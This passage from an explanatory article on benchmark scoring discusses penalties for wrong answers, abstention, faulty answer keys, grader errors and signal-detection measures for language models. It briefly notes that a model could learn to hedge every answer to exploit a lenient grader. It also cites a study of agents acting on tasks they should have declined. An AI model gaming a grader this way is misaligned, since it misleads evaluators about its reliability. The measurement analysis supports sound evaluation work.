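| Score with a penalty of 9 | −100 | 14 |

At a penalty of 3, the threshold t is 75%. Model A answers every question, but its accuracy is only five percentage points above the threshold. Model B's accuracy is 21 points above it, but it answers less than a quarter of the questions. Someone who can check the answers would probably prefer Model A, and someone who can't might prefer Model B.

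Another model, Model C, could give exactly the same replies as Model B. If an evaluator then makes both answer the 76 questions they skipped, Model B gets 7 right and Model C gets 57. That brings Model C to 80 right answers, the same as Model A, and Model B to only 30. Because their original replies are identical, B and C get the same score under any penalty, and both have a plain accuracy of 23%. A benchmark that allows abstention therefore partly measures willingness to answer, as does an exam with a "don't know" option.

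### Thirty-one models under six marking schemes

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested how much the scoring method changes the ranking of real models. The researchers gave 31 models 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level topics). The models included GPT-OSS, Llama, Command R and several generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

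The six schemes came from education. Negative marking used the formula-scoring penalty and let models abstain. Two schemes were versions of elimination, in which crossing out the correct option either forfeited all credit for the question or lost a full mark. The other three were confidence-based marking, probability marking and answering until correct. Each prompt explained the task and the marks. As a control, the researchers reworded the ordinary accuracy prompt without changing the scoring.

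The table shows how closely each scheme's ranking matched the ranking by accuracy, where 1 means an identical order. The ARC figures come from the paper, and the others are calculated from the ranks it lists.

| Scheme | ARC | MMLU | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reworded prompt | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
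| Elimination | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Probability marking | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Answering until correct | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Negative marking ranked the models in an order close to their order by accuracy, and on ARC it changed the ranking no more than rewording the prompt did. Elimination changed the ARC ranking most. But the 14 most accurate models on ARC all scored between 96.6% and 98.1%, so a few more right or wrong answers could move a model several places.

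Answer-until-correct scoring made the largest difference on SuperGPQA, where three models ran out of time. GPT-5.2 rose from 18th to 3rd and GPT-4.1 from 17th to 4th, while GPT-5 Nano fell from 4th to 13th. The stronger GPT models usually changed their answers when told they were wrong, but GPT-5 Nano seldom did. The scheme therefore rewards models for how they respond to feedback, which ordinary accuracy does not measure.

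Some of the change under probability marking probably comes from formatting. Llama 3.1 70B got 75% of the MMLU questions right under the ordinary prompt but scored 0.2 out of 100 under probability marking. To score that low, the model would have to be nearly certain of a wrong option on almost every question, so it more likely failed to give its probabilities in the required form. GLM-4.6 also fell suspiciously far, from 87.5 to 46.1. Without these two models, the correlation on MMLU rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

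On SuperGPQA, Command R7B came last in accuracy, with 15%, but 12th under probability marking, with a score of 53. The scale runs from 0 for certainty in a wrong option to 100 for certainty in the right one, and splitting the probability evenly among ten options earns 55. A model can thus rank fairly high by spreading its probability evenly when it doesn't know the answer. A scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities should reward this, but it makes the ranking a poor measure of knowledge.

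The researchers also compared each ranking with LLM Arena, where users vote for the replies they prefer. The ranking based on answering until correct agreed best with the votes. On ARC, among GPT and open-weight models only, its correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.86, against 0.79 for accuracy. A variant in which the model reviewed its first answer a single time reached 0.89. With only about 20 models, a gap of 0.07 could easily be chance. The same pattern appeared on all three datasets, but these are not independent confirmations, since the models and votes were largely the same.

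The researchers suggest that users like models that adapt well to correction. That is plausible, but popularity is a limited test of a scoring rule meant to discourage errors, because a voter who doesn't notice a confident mistake may prefer it to "I don't know".

### What a high rank correlation shows

Formula scoring can change the ranking only if some models abstain, and most rarely did on ARC or MMLU, so the high correlation for negative marking does not mean that penalties hardly matter. We can infer little from it about penalties of 3 or 9, which give models a much stronger reason to abstain and deduct far more points for wrong answers.

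A high correlation is also easier to get when the models differ widely. Accuracy on MMLU ranged from 63% to 94%, and the weakest models stay near the bottom under almost any scoring rule. Developers usually want to compare models with much closer scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 15th to 24th on MMLU under negative marking, although the overall correlation was 0.95.

Changes in rank can also come from the prompt. Under negative marking, Llama 3.1 405B's MMLU score rose from 68.9 to 79.6, and its rank rose from 28th to 19th. A penalty cannot raise the score for the same set of replies, so the new prompt must have changed what the model wrote. The reworded accuracy prompt raised the score nearly as much, to 79.4.

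Even a perfect correlation between accuracy and negatively marked scores would not show that either is valid. Both use the same questions and answer keys, so a model that had memorised the test would do well on both. A low correlation isn't evidence of validity either. *Check The Scoreboard* interprets it as a sign that a scheme measures separate abilities, but formatting failures and random error also lower correlations. To show that a penalised score measures reliability in use, researchers would need to compare it with something outside the test, such as how often people act on a model's wrong answers.

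### Wrong answer keys cost more under a penalty

Suppose a perfect model answers every question, but the key marks it wrong on a share e of them. Its coverage is 1 and its apparent accuracy is 1 − e, so its score is

(1 − e − t)/(1 − t) = 1 − e/(1 − t)

Each percentage point of faulty questions therefore costs one point under plain accuracy, but ten points when t is 0.9.

| Right answers marked wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
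|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| 5% | 95 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| 10% | 90 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| One-third | 67 | 33 | −33 | −233 |

Faulty questions are common enough for this to matter. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% had errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, are invalid. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96%.

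Specialized benchmarks can have much higher error rates. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged likely errors in 26.6% of the test questions in MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. The research organization Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

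Not all of these figures are estimates of e, because audits also count ambiguous wording and other faults that a perfect model might overcome. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. But some of the revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't count toward a model's score.

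Zhai and colleagues tested models before and after the revision. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. If it answered every question, the revision would raise its score by about 20 points with a penalty of 1 and about 100 points with a penalty of 9. Its calibration error also fell, from 45 to 36, so some of its apparent overconfidence had come from flaws in the test. The gains may be slightly too large, because the reviewers used leading models to help check the answers and may have favoured answers those models tend to give.

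The order of the models stayed the same in their main results, except that two tied models separated. *From Small to Large* (2026) found a similar result with twelve models on medical questions. Removing 125 questions that an AI auditor had flagged raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed the order. On GSM8K, by contrast, Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after other researchers revised the questions.

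Wrong answer keys harm strong models most, because a larger share of their apparent errors are correct answers. In *From Small to Large*, all twelve models were marked wrong on 94 questions where at least eight of them gave the same answer. The audit rejected the key on 59 of these. A penalty for errors gives more weight to questions where good models agree and the key is wrong.

A faulty key also changes when a model should answer. Suppose a fraction e of the key's answers are wrong, and a model's wrong answer never matches a wrong key. A model with confidence p then has a p(1 − e) chance of being marked right, so it should answer when p is above t/(1 − e), where t is the stated confidence threshold. If e were 6.49%, a stated threshold of 90% would require 96% confidence. At any threshold above 93.5%, even a model that knew every answer would score best by abstaining on every question.

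Checking answer keys takes expert time. Truong and colleagues reduce this work by looking for questions on which models' answers don't fit the pattern of the rest of the test. They picked out 50 suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of them, depending on the benchmark. The method needs results from many models, ideally 60 to 80. Repairs can also introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro tried to make questions harder by adding options that a language model wrote as wrong answers, but *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that this left some questions with several right answers.

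### Graders that misread hedged replies

Under plain accuracy, it doesn't matter if a grader mistakes a wrong answer for an abstention, because both score zero. Under a penalty of 9, each such mistake gives the model nine extra marks. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and the grader counts three of those answers as abstentions because they are worded tentatively, the score rises by 27 marks.

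Graders usually see the reference answer, which could make this worse. A grader might count "probably 1912, but I can't confirm it" as correct if 1912 is right, and as an abstention if it is wrong. A model trained with such a grader could learn to hedge every answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) used different AI judges for training and evaluation to keep models from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. This protects the test only if the two judges don't share those weaknesses.

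The grader for *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark about when models should abstain, matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. Moon's main grader matched human labels on 97% of 240 random replies, but on only 87% of 60 replies where it had disagreed with a simpler, rule-based grader.

The definition of an abstention can affect a score more than the grader's accuracy does. In Moon's tests of the stated rule, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and the grader classed another 7.7% as abstentions even though they did not. For the final OLMo 3 at a 75% threshold, two scoring methods differed by 31 marks per hundred questions, and 27 of those marks came from how they treated undeclared abstentions.

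A fixed reply format removes most of this ambiguity. *Check The Scoreboard* had models write "ABSTAIN" in the answer field, so a program could identify abstentions. But the format may also affect whether a model abstains, as Moon's extra line did.

### Questions with no answer

Some benchmark questions have no correct answer, and abstaining on them is a sign of understanding. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. A grasshopper and a frog hold a jumping contest, but because of a typing error, the problem compares the grasshopper's jump with its own instead of the frog's. It then asks how far the frog jumped. The answer key gives 11 inches, so a model gets the mark for guessing what the writer meant but not for pointing out the error. Gema and colleagues also found MMLU questions with no correct option,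 possibly because someone had shortened a list of five options to four.

A penalty only partly fixes this, because abstaining on an impossible question now scores higher than a wrong answer but no higher than abstaining on an ordinary question out of ignorance. The MedCalc audit suggests rewarding models that reply "not available" when a question can't be answered. AbstentionBench goes further by labeling every question by whether abstaining is appropriate, and it found that more accurate models were not better at abstaining.

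Giving a full mark for abstaining on impossible questions requires reliable labels of which questions are impossible. It also raises the score of a model that always abstains. If a fifth of the questions are impossible, that model gets 20 marks out of 100, so evaluators should report its score alongside the others.

### Measuring knowledge and abstention separately

An evaluator can separate Model B from Model C by asking for a best guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did. If b is the accuracy of those guesses, then

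Forced-answer accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × b

This gives 30% for Model B and 80% for Model C. The difference between a and b also shows how well a model chose which questions to skip. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B was right on 54% of the questions it chose to answer and on 11% of those it had to be forced to answer.

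The follow-up takes one extra request per abstention. Running the whole test again without the option to abstain takes more requests, but it also shows whether the option changes the model's behavior. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78.4% of a set of logic questions right when it had to answer. When the researchers added an "Unknown" option, it abstained on 42.4%. Since it had got 21.6% wrong without that option, at least 49% of its abstentions must have been on questions it had answered correctly.

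A difficulty with separate runs is that a model may answer differently in each. Moon compared models' actual abstentions with those they would have made by following their self-assessments. The actual abstentions withheld about seven more right answers per hundred. That figure ranged from one to fifteen depending on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts.

A chart of accuracy against coverage shows more than any single score. The evaluator has the model answer every question, sorts the answers by confidence, and plots the accuracy of the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. Any point above a horizontal line at height t corresponds to a positive score. The evaluator can also plot the model's own decisions about whether to answer as a separate point.

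Moon's results at a 50% threshold show why accuracy and the share of questions answered both matter. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the 12 small checkpoints answered 7% of questions and got 82% of those right, scoring about 5 marks per hundred questions. When a program applied the threshold for them, they answered 46% and got 71% of those right, scoring about 18.

Comparing models at the same coverage removes the effect of how readily each one answers. But drawing the chart requires a confidence figure for every answer, and getting that figure may take an extra request or several repeated answers. Two models' curves can also cross, in which case neither model is better at every level of coverage.

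Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, offers a more compact summary. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to a model's decisions about when to act. For abstention, let H be the share of cases where the model should abstain and does, and F the share where it should answer but abstains. With z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the two measures are

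Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the model distinguishes cases where it should abstain from cases where it shouldn't, and the criterion measures its bias towards answering. A model that abstains in 80% of the cases where it should and 20% of those where it shouldn't has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a criterion of zero. A model that abstains in 50% and just under 5% of those cases, respectively, has the same sensitivity but a criterion of 0.84, which indicates a bias towards answering.

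*AgentAbstain* (2026) applied these measures to AI agents that were given some tasks they should have declined. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, sensitivity rose only slightly, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was readier to act but hardly better at recognising when it shouldn't. GPT-5.5 also acted more readily than GPT-5.4, but its sensitivity improved from 1.37 to 1.78. An abstention rate alone would not show whether a model's sensitivity had changed or only its readiness to act.

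These measures require each case to be labelled as one the model should answer or one it should decline. On an ordinary question benchmark, an evaluator can label a question as one to decline if the model gets it wrong when forced to answer. The formulas also assume that the model's evidence follows bell curves of equal width for both kinds of case, and they give infinite values if a model never abstains or always does.

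Rescoring one set of replies at several penalties costs almost nothing and shows where the ranking changes, as with Models A and B. Each stated threshold needs its own run, which costs about as much as an ordinary accuracy test. In *Check The Scoreboard*, negative marking used slightly fewer tokens (the units of text developers pay for) than ordinary scoring on SuperGPQA, while answering until correct used about 29 times as many input tokens.

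An evaluator can save money by testing the extra thresholds on a random sample, but steep penalties require large samples. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right and 10% wrong, and abstains on the rest. On 500 questions, its accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, its score has a standard error of 13 marks out of 100. A sample that measures accuracy well may therefore be far too small to rank similar models by score.
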